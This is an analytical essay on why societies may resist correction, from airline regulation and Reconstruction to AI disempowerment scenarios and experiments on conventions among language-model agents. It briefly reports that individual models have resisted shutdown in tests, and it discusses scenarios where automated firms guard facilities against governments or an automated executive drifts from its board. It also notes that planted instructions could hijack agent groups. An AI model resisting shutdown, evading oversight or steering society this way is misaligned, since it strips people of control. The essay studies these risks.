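*A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the book's conclusion by Moss and Carpenter, describes the Federal Radio Commission's 1927 refusal to open more of the radio spectrum to broadcasting. The refusal protected existing stations from competition, and historians had blamed those stations for it. But a study in the same book found no evidence that they had applied improper pressure, and listeners and manufacturers had also supported the decision.

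*What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a New Rambler review of Carpenter and Moss's book, calls their definition of capture "exceptionally demanding" because the public interest is so hard to identify. Carpenter and Moss admit that they may miss real cases, but they think false accusations are more common.

Carpenter and Moss's definition of regulatory capture requires intent, so it excludes capture that nobody wanted. In their book, the political scientist Nolan McCarty shows that regulators may depend on a very complex industry for information, and that their decisions can then favour the industry even while they pursue the public interest. If a bank's supervisor depended on the bank in this way, an investigation that met Carpenter and Moss's standard would clear both the supervisor and the bank, and lending would stay as it was.

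### How American airlines lost their regulator

Carpenter and Moss suggest that the Civil Aeronautics Board comes closest of any American agency to meeting their standard, although they call proof elusive even there. Congress created the Board in 1938. Airlines were the main lobbyists for it, according to *Deregulating the Airlines*, a review from the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours deregulation. The Board decided which airlines could fly which routes and at what fares. Robson, who chaired the Board from 1975 to 1977, recounts in *Airline Deregulation* that it once took eight years to let Continental fly between San Diego and Denver.

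Economists had objected for decades. The Hoover Institution traces their case back to 1949 and gives most weight to a 1965 article by the law professor Michael Levine. Levine showed that fares on flights within California, which the Board had no power over, were about half those on interstate routes of similar length.

In 1975 Senator Edward Kennedy held hearings that drew public attention to airline regulation, and President Ford proposed a bill to deregulate the industry. Most of the large airlines opposed the bill. Union members did too, because they feared for their jobs, according to FEE, a free-market publisher. Meanwhile the Civil Aeronautics Board began to change from within. Bailey's *Air Transportation Deregulation* credits much of this change to the economist Alfred Kahn, who led the Board's reforms in 1977 and 1978. Congress passed the Airline Deregulation Act in 1978, and the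 Board closed in 1984.

In airlines, trucking and telecommunications, the regulatory commissions took the initiative in deregulation, and influential members of Congress pushed for even more, according to Derthick and Quirk's *The Politics of Deregulation* (1985). Political scientists had not expected this, because the usual view was that regulators, industries and members of Congress all had a stake in preserving the rules. The summary of their account in McDonnell's *What caused airline deregulation* stresses congressional hearings that shamed the regulators, the work of economists, and the appointment of reformers such as Kahn.

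Sam Peltzman, whose model of incomplete capture balanced an industry's profits against its customers' anger, offered another explanation in 1989. He argued that regulation can use up the profits that make it worth defending. The Board kept fares high but let airlines compete through more frequent flights and better service, so their costs rose towards their fares. TR News (2018), a transport research magazine, adds that inflation and oil prices eroded airline profits in the 1970s.

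Shrinking profits probably made the airlines easier to defeat, but that doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because most of the large airlines still fought the bill and its supporters had to overcome their opposition. Peltzman also conceded that his account fitted trucking badly, because truckers still had a lot to lose when Congress opened their industry to competition in 1980.

The unions and most of the large airlines clearly wanted the resistance. It also hardened under pressure, since they had little reason to campaign for the Board until someone threatened it. The arrangement outlasted every chairman for almost forty years, until Robson and Kahn ended it with help from Congress and the state of the economy. An observer in 1970 might have called it a robust agent-agnostic process, but changing the people in charge achieved far more than Stigler would have expected.

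Abolishing the Board ended the large airlines' legal protection, but they kept some advantages of size, and the industry did not become as competitive as some reformers had hoped. The American Prospect (1992) reports that World Airways had costs up to 20% lower than those of American and United between Newark and Los Angeles. World Airways still disappeared while its rivals grew, because large airlines could feed passengers through their hubs and cut fares selectively against newcomers. According to Econlib's *Airline Deregulation*, the Department of Transportation found in 1990 that fares at the eight most concentrated hubs were 18.7% higher than in similar markets elsewhere.

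### The American South after 1865

The Union's victory and the Thirteenth Amendment ended slavery for about four million people in 1865. Within months, Southern legislatures began to pass Black Codes to control the freed people. Mississippi's code required them to carry written proof of a home or job each January. Sheriffs could arrest those without work as vagrants and hire them out to anyone who paid their fines.

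Congress responded by changing who held formal power. In 1867 it put ten Southern states under military command until they adopted constitutions that let Black men vote, and in 1870 the Fifteenth Amendment prohibited racial restrictions on voting. Black men voted in large numbers and held offices as high as the United States Senate.

But Congress did not redistribute the land. During the war, General Sherman had set aside coastal land for freed families in plots of up to forty acres, but President Andrew Johnson returned most of it to its former owners. Most freed families therefore had to farm someone else's land. Many became sharecroppers, who commonly gave the landowner half the crop and bought supplies on credit against the rest. Sharecropping differed from slavery in that families worked separate plots rather than in gangs under an overseer, and many moved to another farm at the end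 of the year. But debt, vagrancy laws, and laws that punished employers for hiring away each other's workers made moving harder.

Landowners and their allies also attacked the new voters directly. The Ku Klux Klan and similar groups murdered Black voters and officials. Federal troops and prosecutors broke the first Klan in the early 1870s, but by 1877 the federal government had stopped using troops to protect the South's remaining Republican governments. From 1890 Southern states adopted new constitutions with poll taxes and literacy tests. The number of registered Black voters in Louisiana fell from more than 130,000 in 1896 to about 1,300 in 1904. Most Black Southerners could not vote freely until after the Voting Rights Act of 1965.

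Acemoglu and Robinson use the South as an example of their model, in which an elite makes up for lost formal power by investing in actual power. The early years fit this pattern well. Once the landowners' side had won, it also took back formal power, which the model also allows. But farm workers' continued poverty is not all evidence of resistance. They would probably have stayed poor for some time even under fair elections, because the war had destroyed much of the South's wealth, credit was scarce and cotton prices fell.

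Many people in this history wanted the resistance. Legislators wrote their aims into statutes, and many white Southerners who owned no plantation supported them. Yet the order did not depend on any particular person. It lasted for generations, even as some planters went bankrupt, merchants took over much of the lending, and governors changed. Violence grew when Black men gained the vote, but it fell where the federal government prosecuted the Klan in earnest. More pressure provoked more resistance up to a point and reduced resistance beyond that point, but the federal government then stopped applying pressure.

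Much of the airlines' advantage came from a power that the state exercised for them, so Congress could remove that advantage by closing an office. Southern landowners had land, credit and armed supporters, so the new voters needed the state to keep protecting them year after year. The lending country's law on human review is closer to the Southern case in one respect, because someone has to keep enforcing it after parliament has turned to other matters.

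### Reforms that nobody proposes

Both histories include an open fight, which is partly why historians know so much about them. Resistance can also keep anyone from suggesting a reform. Avent-Holt (2012) writes in *Organizing Markets* that airline regulation "persisted largely unquestioned" from 1938 until the economic crisis of the 1970s. A researcher in 1960 who counted defeated airline bills might have found very few and concluded that the industry hardly resisted reform.

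The same problem affects any count of successes. Suppose an industry benefits from twenty harmful rules, and reformers attack only the four they think they can beat. If they repeal three, their success rate is 75%, but seventeen rules remain. A lack of challenges doesn't prove resistance either, since people may leave a rule alone because they are content with it. A comparison with California, where the rule did not apply, exposed the cost of the Board. A country that automated all its lending at once would have no such comparison unless it deliberately kept a few towns where people still decided on loans.

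All of this evidence also comes from societies where people did the work. When the Board closed, the airlines already employed people who could plan routes and set fares. Freed families knew how to farm but lacked land and protection. Neither reform had to wait for a country to relearn a skill it had handed over to machines, so neither case shows how long relearning would take or who would pay for it.

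## Scenarios in which an AI economy cannot be corrected

No country has yet handed most of its work to AI, so people have had to use imagined scenarios to study whether such a country could still change course. We can check whether any step in a scenario requires an AI system that refuses to be switched off, but we can't use the scenario to determine how likely its ending is.

### The Production Web

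In 2021 Critch published several versions of one such story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Software companies start selling programs that recommend business decisions, and managers find that the programs can direct their staff without them. Firms that are slow to automate fall behind. The most automated firms increasingly trade materials, construction, utilities and robot-made goods with one another, until as a group they need nothing from anyone else. Critch calls this group the Production Web. Its firms replace their workers, giving them generous retirement packages, and sell people an abundance of goods at very low prices.

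Human-run banks are too slow for these firms, so they switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the paper trail. Board members can't tell whether their own companies are serving people or merely keeping them content. Antitrust lawsuits fail because courts usually ask whether consumers are worse off, and goods have never been cheaper. By the time people agree that the firms are pursuing the wrong ends, everyone depends on them for basic needs, and the firms' facilities are too well defended to shut down. Eventually the firms use up things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

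Critch then changes who does what.

| Version | What firms automate first | Banks and governments |
|---|---|---|
| Management first | Managers' work | Firms abandon the banks, and regulators lose track of the firms |
| Engineering first | Programmers' work | As above |
| Banks adapt | Managers' work | Banks automate too. Countries with loose rules boom, and strict ones loosen theirs or fall behind |
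| Automated organisations | Deal-making between companies | Favourable news and gifts of houses, cars and yachts weaken opposition within two years |

All four versions end in the same way, but they would not all be plausible if every AI system were corrigible. The early steps would still be plausible, because a firm can adopt obedient software to keep up with its rivals. The well-defended facilities are harder to explain, because a corrigible system would not guard a factory against its own owners, though it might guard one against the government if the owners told it to. In the version with automated organisations, armed drones visit some heads of state to pressure them to comply, which corrigible machines would do only if someone in charge of them wanted it.

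The version in which banks adapt most resembles the lending country. Some people ask their governments to shut down the Production Web, but the governments find they could do so only by fighting a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them. No machine has to disobey for this to happen. But some of the resistance is deliberate, because the people who depend on the companies have a vested interest in preventing the shutdown.

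### Competition as a control loop

A robust agent-agnostic process is one that plays out regardless of which agents carry out its steps. Critch's everyday example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one of them, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. The people in front choose the route, but it hardly matters who they are. Someone who wanted to keep one friend away from the restaurant might find it easier to change the whole group's plan than to persuade that friend to drop out.

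Critch suggests that a process this robust probably contains a control loop, something that brings it back on course after a disturbance. In the Production Web, the loop is driven by competitive pressure to produce. If one firm keeps its human managers, faster firms take its customers, and slow banks either automate or lose business. We could therefore predict that machines will replace people even if we didn't know which jobs would go first, and closing any one company would not change the prediction. Critch proposes reducing the pressure to a tolerable level, although he says nobody has yet worked out what that level would be.

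Critch wrote every version of the story and chose each ending, so their agreement illustrates robustness but is not evidence for it. The loop also has to remove slow firms quickly, because one that took fifty years to do so would leave plenty of time to change the rules. A reader commenting on the essay points out that nearly all the scenarios assume that much of the economy always makes the most efficient change available. Large companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may object to automation.

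Critch warns against treating these processes as agents because he thinks this would confuse more than it helps. For readers who still want to, he offers a loose definition, under which a process that runs on several agents is itself an agent if its boundary cuts across theirs and it tends to keep working when someone interferes with one of them. List's definition is much stricter, requiring preferences and an ability to act on them. Competition resembles a power-seeking agent in that it can undo a disturbance, but it does not represent a future state and act to reach it.

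In a shorter story about human oversight in the same essay, two countries each build an AI system to detect an attack. In one version the systems retaliate automatically, and in the other a team of people retaliates whenever the system reports an attack. In both versions, one system malfunctions and the resulting war kills everyone. The people make no difference because they are instructed to act on the machine's report, much like a loan officer who confirms whatever appears on the screen.

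### Whether loyal firms would do this

In the discussion that followed, the AI researcher Paul Christiano asked why any company would maximise production if its AI systems served its shareholders. He argued that competition might force a company to automate and reinvest most of its profits, but that this does not determine who benefits in the end. A loyal firm could do everything the Production Web firms do and still give its shareholders the proceeds when they asked. If food and air were running out, it would work as hard to secure them as it had to build factories. A loyal chief executive would also tell the board where things were heading. Christiano found the story frightening only to the extent that its AI systems fail to do what their owners want.

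He also thought that looking after people would cost very little. He estimated that if one owner reinvests 95% of her income while everyone else reinvests 99%, her share of the economy will have fallen by about half by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to what people reinvest, the fall is closer to a third, which strengthens his point.

Critch answered with the example of an automated chief executive that meets its board regularly to check that it is doing what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the executive to hold fewer. The executive may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they never agree to stop, and antitrust law may stand in the way. Christiano replied that a system that keeps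 its owners satisfied from day to day while drifting from what they really want is a standard example of misalignment.

Critch and Christiano disagree partly about the word "aligned", which Critch uses for a matter of degree. Critch's example still works well for a society of corrigible machines. His executive accepts instructions and hides nothing, so it could meet the definition of corrigibility even if it fell short of Christiano's standard for alignment. It would also go back to regular meetings as soon as its board asked. The economy therefore stays on its course because a decision among the boards has stalled.

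Suppose each of two companies earns $10 million a year if both hold the meetings and $6 million if neither does. If only one holds them, it earns $3 million and its rival earns $12 million. Each company earns more by skipping the meetings whatever the other does, so both end up with $6 million. A $4 million fine for skipping would reverse this. If its rival held the meetings, a company would earn $10 million by holding them too and $8 million by skipping them. If its rival skipped them, it would earn $3 million by holding them and $2 million by skipping. A government could therefore solve the boards' problem cheaply, provided it could tell a real meeting from a form filed without one.

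The researcher Carl Shulman made a similar point on a larger scale. By his figures, the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China make up about 40% of the world's economy and a larger share of the AI industry. He argued that their governments already regulate companies for reasons much less serious than human extinction, that honest AI advisers would warn them of the danger, and that they are few enough to reach an agreement. Critch still put the chance of a race between cultures that ends in extinction this century at 10% or more. Neither man derived his view from a model, and they disagreed mainly about how well governments would bargain.

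### Why institutions have needed people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends the worry from firms to states and culture. It argues that all three have served people partly because people vote, strike, protest and choose what to buy, but more because people do the work. An institution that needs workers, taxpayers and soldiers has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and fairly content, even if nobody in charge cares about them. In the United States, labour income equals about 60% of national output and consumer spending about 70%, so people account for most of both supply and demand.

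Kulveit and colleagues draw their evidence about states largely from countries that depend on oil revenue. A government with oil revenue needs less tax from its citizens, and it can use the money to keep elites and the army loyal. Kulveit and colleagues expect that a government funded by taxes on AI profits would be in a similar position. It would also have less to fear from its own forces if obedient drones replaced soldiers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd.

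AI could take away much of the leverage that strikes give workers over a government. Suppose taxes on wages supply 60% of a government's revenue, so that a month-long general strike costs it 5% of a year's revenue. If AI cuts the share from wage taxes to 6%, the same strike costs 0.5%. A strike by the few people who maintain the data centres might cost far more, so this small group could gain leverage while most workers lost it.

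The comparison with oil has some force but is inconclusive. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. In many countries, governments hesitate to cut pensions because retired people vote, even though they no longer work. But most working-age people in these countries have jobs, and their armies consist of human soldiers, so neither example shows how much influence votes would have if a government needed nobody's labour.

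In this part of the theory, people have fewer means to press for reform, even though no selection, lobby or voting rule blocks it. Earlier models do not describe this mechanism. It resembles an agent fighting its off switch only in wording, because the switch is still available but the people who might press it grow weaker.

Kulveit and colleagues appeal to selection in their summary, where they say without qualification that those who resist the pressure to adopt AI will eventually lose their place to those who don't. In the body of the paper, they say only that firms with strict human oversight would "likely" be at a significant disadvantage. They expect AI systems to make better and faster decisions, and a company can copy a program far more cheaply than it can train a person. Employers also pay social security contributions and must follow rules on wages and safety, while using AI systems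 brings few comparable costs. But Kulveit and colleagues don't estimate how large the disadvantage would be or how quickly firms would close because of it. As in the example of the hundred firms, the result also depends on which firms enter the market and which ones the law penalises. Part of the disadvantage comes from the law, so a parliament could reduce it by taxing AI or making human workers cheaper to employ.

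The case is stronger for a mechanism called anticipatory disinvestment, in which people stop learning a skill, and firms stop teaching it, because they expect machines to take it over. A student who thinks banks will automate lending before she graduates will study something else. When parliament later demands human loan officers, the country has too few, perhaps even if the software turned out to be worse than expected. Nobody opposes the reform, but the expectation of automation alone makes automation hard to reverse, and it can do so before the machines arrive.

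### Corrections that move the problem elsewhere

Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between institutions can do harm as easily as it can keep them in check. The state regulates companies and public opinion restrains the state, but the tobacco industry spent decades using its money to shape both government policy and public attitudes. Companies that profit from replacing workers would have the same reason to lobby and advertise, and their profits would pay for more of both.

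This is the kind of vested interest that the economic models describe, and the people involved plainly want what they are lobbying for. The historical examples show that harmful influence can spread from one system to another, but not that it will outweigh helpful influence, and Kulveit and colleagues themselves describe the links between systems as neutral. Their conclusion also requires that companies which favour automation gain power faster than the groups that want to restrain them.

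Even a successful correction can make later ones harder. Suppose that AI puts most people out of work, so the government taxes AI profits and pays everyone enough to live on. The government no longer depends on its citizens for revenue, and they now depend on it for their income. If they later object to how it uses AI in the courts or the police, they have little to bargain with. In the terms of Acemoglu and Robinson's model, they have lost much of their actual power even though they keep their formal power.

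Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, and expect it elsewhere too. For example, a government that regulates AI-made media might protect its citizens from manipulation, but would also gain more control over what they hear about the government. Giving citizens more direct control over the state would make the state more vulnerable to whatever was manipulating the citizens.

This step fits the phrase "no one wants it" better than any other in the paper. Everyone may sincerely want the payments, and the loss of leverage is a side effect. Kulveit and colleagues argue the point step by step, though they show only that it could happen. Giving citizens shares in the AI companies might avoid it, because they would depend less on the government's goodwill. But Kulveit and colleagues cite an essay by Beren Millidge arguing that owning capital is not enough to keep power during rapid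 growth, since England's landed aristocracy lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution.

Kulveit and colleagues also explain why direct limits on AI might provoke more resistance as they become stricter. A stricter limit sacrifices more value, so companies gain more by evading it and countries gain more by not adopting it. A bank has little reason to go to court over a rule that costs it $1 million a year, but it may bring several lawsuits over one that costs $100 million. They therefore think that such limits will serve mostly as stopgaps unless countries coordinate, and coordination raises the problem of the stalled decision again.

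"Gradual Disempowerment" makes its boldest claim when it says that people's loss of influence could become effectively irreversible. It argues that oppressive systems in the past still needed people and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs, whereas an economy that ran without people would lack that limit. This explains why one familiar way of regaining influence might disappear, but it does not show that every way would. The paper holds that it is still possible to intervene, and proposes measuring how many decisions AI systems make, taxing AI revenue to subsidise human participation, and building AI delegates that can represent people's interests at machine speed.

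### Backlash, conflict and slow adoption

Almost nobody in these scenarios fights back, which Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, considers their main weakness. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues, like the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh in a similar scenario, include only feedback that makes things worse. Real societies also produce feedback that slows or reverses a change, because people notice what is happening to them and organise.

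Jedlička thinks a single loss of power that is both global and permanent is unlikely, because he expects people to resist AI and countries to respond to it differently. English textile workers, the Luddites, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. He expects stronger reactions to AI, partly because it threatens skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than weavers were. Countries also start from different positions. The European Union has strong traditions of market regulation and social protection, China's ruling party keeps tight control over the economy, and the United States has mostly left AI companies alone.

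Jedlička adds that people act on what they believe about a technology, whether or not it is true. A sound bank can fail because its customers expect it to fail and withdraw their money. Similarly, if enough people expected AI to disempower them, they might force through laws that prevented it. He calls it a "social singularity" when people's anticipation of very advanced AI causes a break in their society's development and changes the course of AI itself. On this view, a story like the Production Web might help prevent the outcome it describes.

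The criticism is partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues say little about revolt, beyond suggesting that governments with advanced AI could predict unrest and shut it down. But they discuss strikes, boycotts, elections and regulation, and give reasons to expect each to weaken. So they expect the feedback Jedlička has in mind to fade, rather than overlooking it. Jedlička's history is also better evidence that resistance occurs than that it succeeds. He grants that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and that a failed uprising may strengthen the existing order for decades or even permanently. He imagines another vested interest, a bloc of "AI-loyalists" whose jobs and investments depend on the AI industry and who would defend it against its opponents.

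A toy calculation, which comes from neither paper, shows what the disagreement turns on. Let *x* be the share of work that machines do. Suppose that the number of people with a grievance grows in proportion to *x*, and that their influence depends entirely on the work people still do, so it is proportional to 1 − *x*. The strength of the opposition is then

*x* × (1 − *x*).

The strength of the push for reform is 0.09 when machines do 10% of the work, rises to 0.25 at 50%, and falls back to 0.09 at 90%. If a reform needs a strength of at least 0.2, it can pass only while machines do between about 28% and 72% of the work. Below that range too few people are angry, and above it the angry people have too little influence.

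Now suppose that a fraction *v* of people's influence comes from votes and other things that do not depend on work. The strength of the opposition becomes

*x* × (1 − (1 − *v*) × *x*),

which equals *v* when machines do everything. If *v* is 0.2 or more, reform remains possible however far automation goes. If it is less, the opportunity eventually closes. Jedlička's argument needs a high *v* and Kulveit and colleagues' needs a low one, and the experience of oil states and pensioners is relevant because it tells us something about *v*. Grievance matters as well. If the generous retirement packages in Critch's story halved it, and influence depended entirely on work, the opposition would never rise above 0.125 and the reform would never pass.

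The speed of automation determines how long the opportunity lasts. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal technology" that will spread slowly, as electricity did, and leave institutions time to adapt. Laboratories may improve their models quickly, but companies need much longer to turn them into dependable products and reorganise work around them. If machines took over another 2% of all work each year, their share would take about 22 years to rise from 28% to 72%. At 10% a year, it would take between four and five years.

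Slow adoption would weaken several steps in the scenarios. Firms that kept people in charge would have longer to find customers who preferred them, schools would have longer to notice a shortage of loan officers, and countries would have longer to run trials and see what their neighbours had done. But the extra time would help only if people used it. American airline regulation lasted forty years, and for most of that time hardly anyone challenged it. A slow change may also never produce the shock that starts a campaign.

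Differences between countries also help, up to a point. A country that kept people in charge of lending could show others what they had given up, as California's air fares did for the rest of America. But in the version of the Production Web where banks adapt, strict countries either loosen their rules or lose importance. Jedlička's variety would last only if competition between countries were weaker than Critch assumes, or if strict countries did well enough to survive.

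### Institutions built to last

A society might also resist correction because someone designed it to. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman conclude that artificial general intelligence would make this possible. They define it as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They argue that with such AI, an institution could pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up. They say little about how likely this is.

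Past regimes have fallen to foreign armies, lost their purpose when leaders died, changed as new technology favoured new values, or collapsed when their own supporters turned on them. A world government would have no foreign enemies, and AI systems need not age. An institution could store its founding values in digital minds and consult fresh copies of those minds on each new question, so that experience could not gradually change its aims. It could also automate its army and police, replacing the supporters who might stage a coup.

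Storing information for so long is easier than it sounds. Suppose that each copy of a record has a 1% chance of damage in a given period, independently of the others. If the institution keeps three copies and restores them all to the majority version, the chance of an error falls to about 0.03%. With five copies it is about 0.001%. Copies don't protect against a mistake in the original or a disaster that destroys them all, so the institution would also have to take care over what it recorded and spread the copies widely.

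This is the only scenario in which the resistance works exactly as it would in a power-seeking agent. The institution has goals, works to stay dominant because dominance serves those goals, and watches for rivals before they become dangerous. Its founders want it to resist correction, even if everyone born later would prefer that it didn't. Corrigible AI would make the founders' project easier, because AI systems would obey the institution as faithfully as the lending systems obey the banks.

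A durable institution can still allow some kinds of change. *AGI and Lock-in* describes one that only a few approved sources, such as democratic votes or moral reflection, can change. It would resist coups and lobbyists but still respond to its citizens. People who fear the Production Web might therefore want to lock in the procedures by which a country corrects itself.

The line between resistance that someone designs and resistance that nobody wants is somewhat blurred. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that the world's values might become fixed without much effort from anyone. This could happen if people stopped ageing, no major technologies remained to be invented, and AI systems were easy to align with any goal and equally good at gaining resources whatever that goal was. The last condition would mean that competition no longer favoured some values over others. Christiano's answer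 to Critch depends on something similar, because he thinks firms that look after people would lose very little by it. If he is right, competition would not drive an AI economy away from what people want, but it would not displace bad values held by the people already in charge either.

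## Experiments with groups of AI agents

Critch and Christiano had to base their arguments on hypothetical firms. Researchers can now run a group of a few dozen AI agents many times and check whether it keeps to a course of action that none of its members prefers. They also need to test each agent alone, rather than assume that none resists correction. Individual models have sometimes resisted shutdown in tests, so a group might resist correction simply because its members do.

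### A bias that appears only in company

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had copies of a language model play the naming game, which researchers use to study how conventions form. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each pick a letter from the same list without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent can see what happened in its own last five interactions. Its instructions are to collect as many points as it can, and they do not mention that it belongs to a group, so nothing rewards the agents for agreeing on one letter across the whole group.

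The main experiments used groups of 24 agents and a list of ten letters. Every agent in a group ran on the same model: Meta's Llama 2, Llama 3 or Llama 3.1 (each with 70 billion parameters), or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With all four models, the groups came to use a single letter after about 15 rounds, or somewhat longer with Llama 2. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement, as did groups that could choose from the whole alphabet.

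Any letter would have worked equally well, so if only chance had decided the winner, each letter should have won about equally often. Ashery and colleagues tested this by cutting the list to Q and M. Agents with no memory of earlier interactions chose M between 48.7% and 50.8% of the time, depending on the model, which was never significantly different from half. But all 40 groups of Llama 3.1 agents settled on M, as did 36 of the 40 groups of Llama 2 agents. All 40 groups of Llama 3 agents also settled on M, even though Llama 3 agents had chosen Q slightly more often at first.

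The result for Claude is weaker. Its groups settled on M 26 times out of 40, and a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time. The effect also depends on the names. Llama 3 groups always preferred X to Y and Alice to Bob, but they chose F over J only 24 times out of 40, which could easily be luck.

Ashery and colleagues traced the bias in Llama 3.1 to the way an agent reacts to its history. After one interaction, an agent almost always repeated a letter that had matched and dropped one that had not, and it still showed no significant preference for either letter. The bias appeared in the third interaction. An agent that had played M against a partner's Q, and then Q against a partner's M, chose M next 85% of the time. An agent with the mirror-image history chose Q only 45% of the time, although the two rates should have been equal if the letters made no difference.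 Overall, agents chose M in 56% of third interactions. More agents then matched on M and repeated it, until everyone used it.

So the claim that no member preferred M is true only in a limited sense. No agent preferred it at the start, but each tended to favour it after certain experiences of playing with others. With enough testing, a researcher could have found this tendency without forming a group. Two letters and a memory of five interactions allow 4⁵ = 1,024 possible histories, and Ashery and colleagues mapped how two of the models reacted to all of them. Even this map was not enough to predict which letter would win, because the outcome also depends on how often each history occurs.

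An audit of the lending country's software could have the same gap. An inspector who tested each system on a fresh application, with no record of what other systems had done, might find it even-handed and still not foresee what forty of them would do together.

Models may also have read about games like this one in training, so Ashery and colleagues repeated the experiment with random strings instead of letters and with reworded instructions. The groups still favoured one option. Barrie and Törnberg disagree with Ashery's team about the naming game, and *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) lists the dispute as untested. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) reports that in another game, where agents decide how much to contribute to a common pot, rephrasing the instructions changed the behaviour of some models, with no consistent pattern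 across model families.

### How many dissenters it takes

With most of the models, a group that had settled on a letter kept it for as long as the game ran. Ashery and colleagues then introduced dissenters, agents that always gave the other letter, and looked for the smallest number that would make the whole group switch.

| Model | Group size | Dissenters needed to overturn M | Dissenters needed to overturn Q |
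|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The zero means that the Llama 3.1 group went back to M without any dissenters, even though the researchers had given every agent a memory in which everybody had always used Q. If we think of the move to Q as a correction, the group undid it, although M earned its members nothing extra and none of them had preferred M at the start.

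People behave in a broadly similar way. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) put 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. Two people at a time saw the same picture of a face and each typed a name for it, earning money if the names matched and losing some if they didn't. Each group soon agreed on a name. People working for the researchers then began to insist on a different one.

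In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25% of the members, an average of 6% of the others were using the new name at the end. Those who tried it generally went back to the old one. In the five groups with 25% or more, most of the others adopted the new name. The largest minority that failed was 21% and the smallest that succeeded was 25%. In one pair of groups, the failed and successful minorities differed by a single person. Centola and colleagues don't expect the threshold to be 25% everywhere. They point out that their subjects had no emotional attachment to the old name, although in their mathematical model a bias in favour of the old name raised the threshold only slightly.

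Their model also predicts that people with shorter memories need fewer dissenters to change their minds. The Llama 3 agents in the table remembered three interactions and the others remembered five, which may explain some of Llama 3's readiness to switch. All four AI models date from 2023 and 2024, and their thresholds differ too much for us to guess the threshold for a newer one.

A threshold of this kind would mislead anyone who tested for resistance by doubling the pressure. Suppose a reformer persuades 10% of a group to use a new name, and then 20%. Hardly anyone else follows in either case, and the reformer may conclude that the group is actively resisting, when another 5% would have been enough. Each member is only continuing to match the partners it usually meets. Unlike the agent in the shutdown model, the group uses no resources to defend itself and doesn't act ahead of a threat.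 It is therefore at most partly like an agent that protects its goal, since they share only the tendency to return to their earlier behavior after a small disturbance.

The dissenters are also an odd model for a parliament, because nobody gave them the right to change anything. If one agent in 48 can overturn a group's norm, the group is as easy to hijack as it is to correct. Ashery and colleagues warn that attackers could plant instructions to steer groups of AI agents towards norms the attackers choose.

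### Replacing everyone who began it

In 1961 Jacobs and Campbell tested whether a group can keep a habit after everyone who started it has left. They used an illusion in which a still point of light in a dark room seems to move. In their laboratory, people who had heard no exaggerated estimates judged that the light moved about 4 inches. Jacobs and Campbell filled most of a group with confederates who said 15 or 16 inches, then replaced the confederates one at a time with newcomers, and later replaced those newcomers with others.

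According to an account on ethology.ru, the exaggeration lasted for several replacements after the last confederate had left, while shrinking towards the normal level. Each newcomer gave slightly lower estimates than the people they had learned from, until the exaggeration disappeared. Jacobs and Campbell had thought that a norm might last indefinitely if enough confederates taught it, but the number of confederates made little clear difference.

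MacNeil and Sherif (1976), in *Norm change over subject generations as a function of arbitrariness*, suspected that 15 to 16 inches was too odd a norm to last. They repeated the experiment in a larger room, with groups of four teenage boys. In groups without confederates, the boys mostly gave estimates between 2 and 8 inches. In other groups, three confederates taught either a moderate norm of 9 to 15 inches or an extreme one of 15 to 21. In each generation, every member gave 30 estimates, and then a newcomer replaced one member.

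| Generation since the last confederate left | Estimates within the moderate norm | Estimates within the extreme norm |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 91% | 63% |
| 2nd | 83% | 28% |
| 4th | 72% | 5% |
| 6th | 37% | 1% |
| 8th | 27% | 2% |

If the longest-serving member left each time, nobody in the group from the fourth generation on had ever heard a confederate. At that point, 72% of estimates still followed the moderate norm. The norm therefore survived the replacement of every actor for a few generations, although nobody in the room had any reason to want it. But there were only two groups for each norm, and the boys cared very little about how far a light seemed to move. MacNeil and Sherif say that people hold on to political and religious attitudes much longer.

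They also describe a 1971 experiment by Weick and Gilfillan that is closer to office work. In each group, three men who could not talk to each other each named a number, and the numbers had to add up to a target. The first men in each group learned a procedure, and newcomers then replaced them over eleven generations. Groups that started with a difficult procedure had switched to an easier one by the fourth generation. Groups that started with an easy one kept it to the end, although other procedures would have been just as easy.

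This suggests that the lending country's law is more fragile than the habit it was meant to replace, because proper review of a loan is the difficult procedure. Even if parliament trained the first loan officers well, each new officer might take a slightly shorter route than the colleague who taught them. After enough turnover, they would all be clicking through, though nobody had decided to stop reviewing. An inspector who retrained the officers every year would play the same role as a confederate who never leaves the group.

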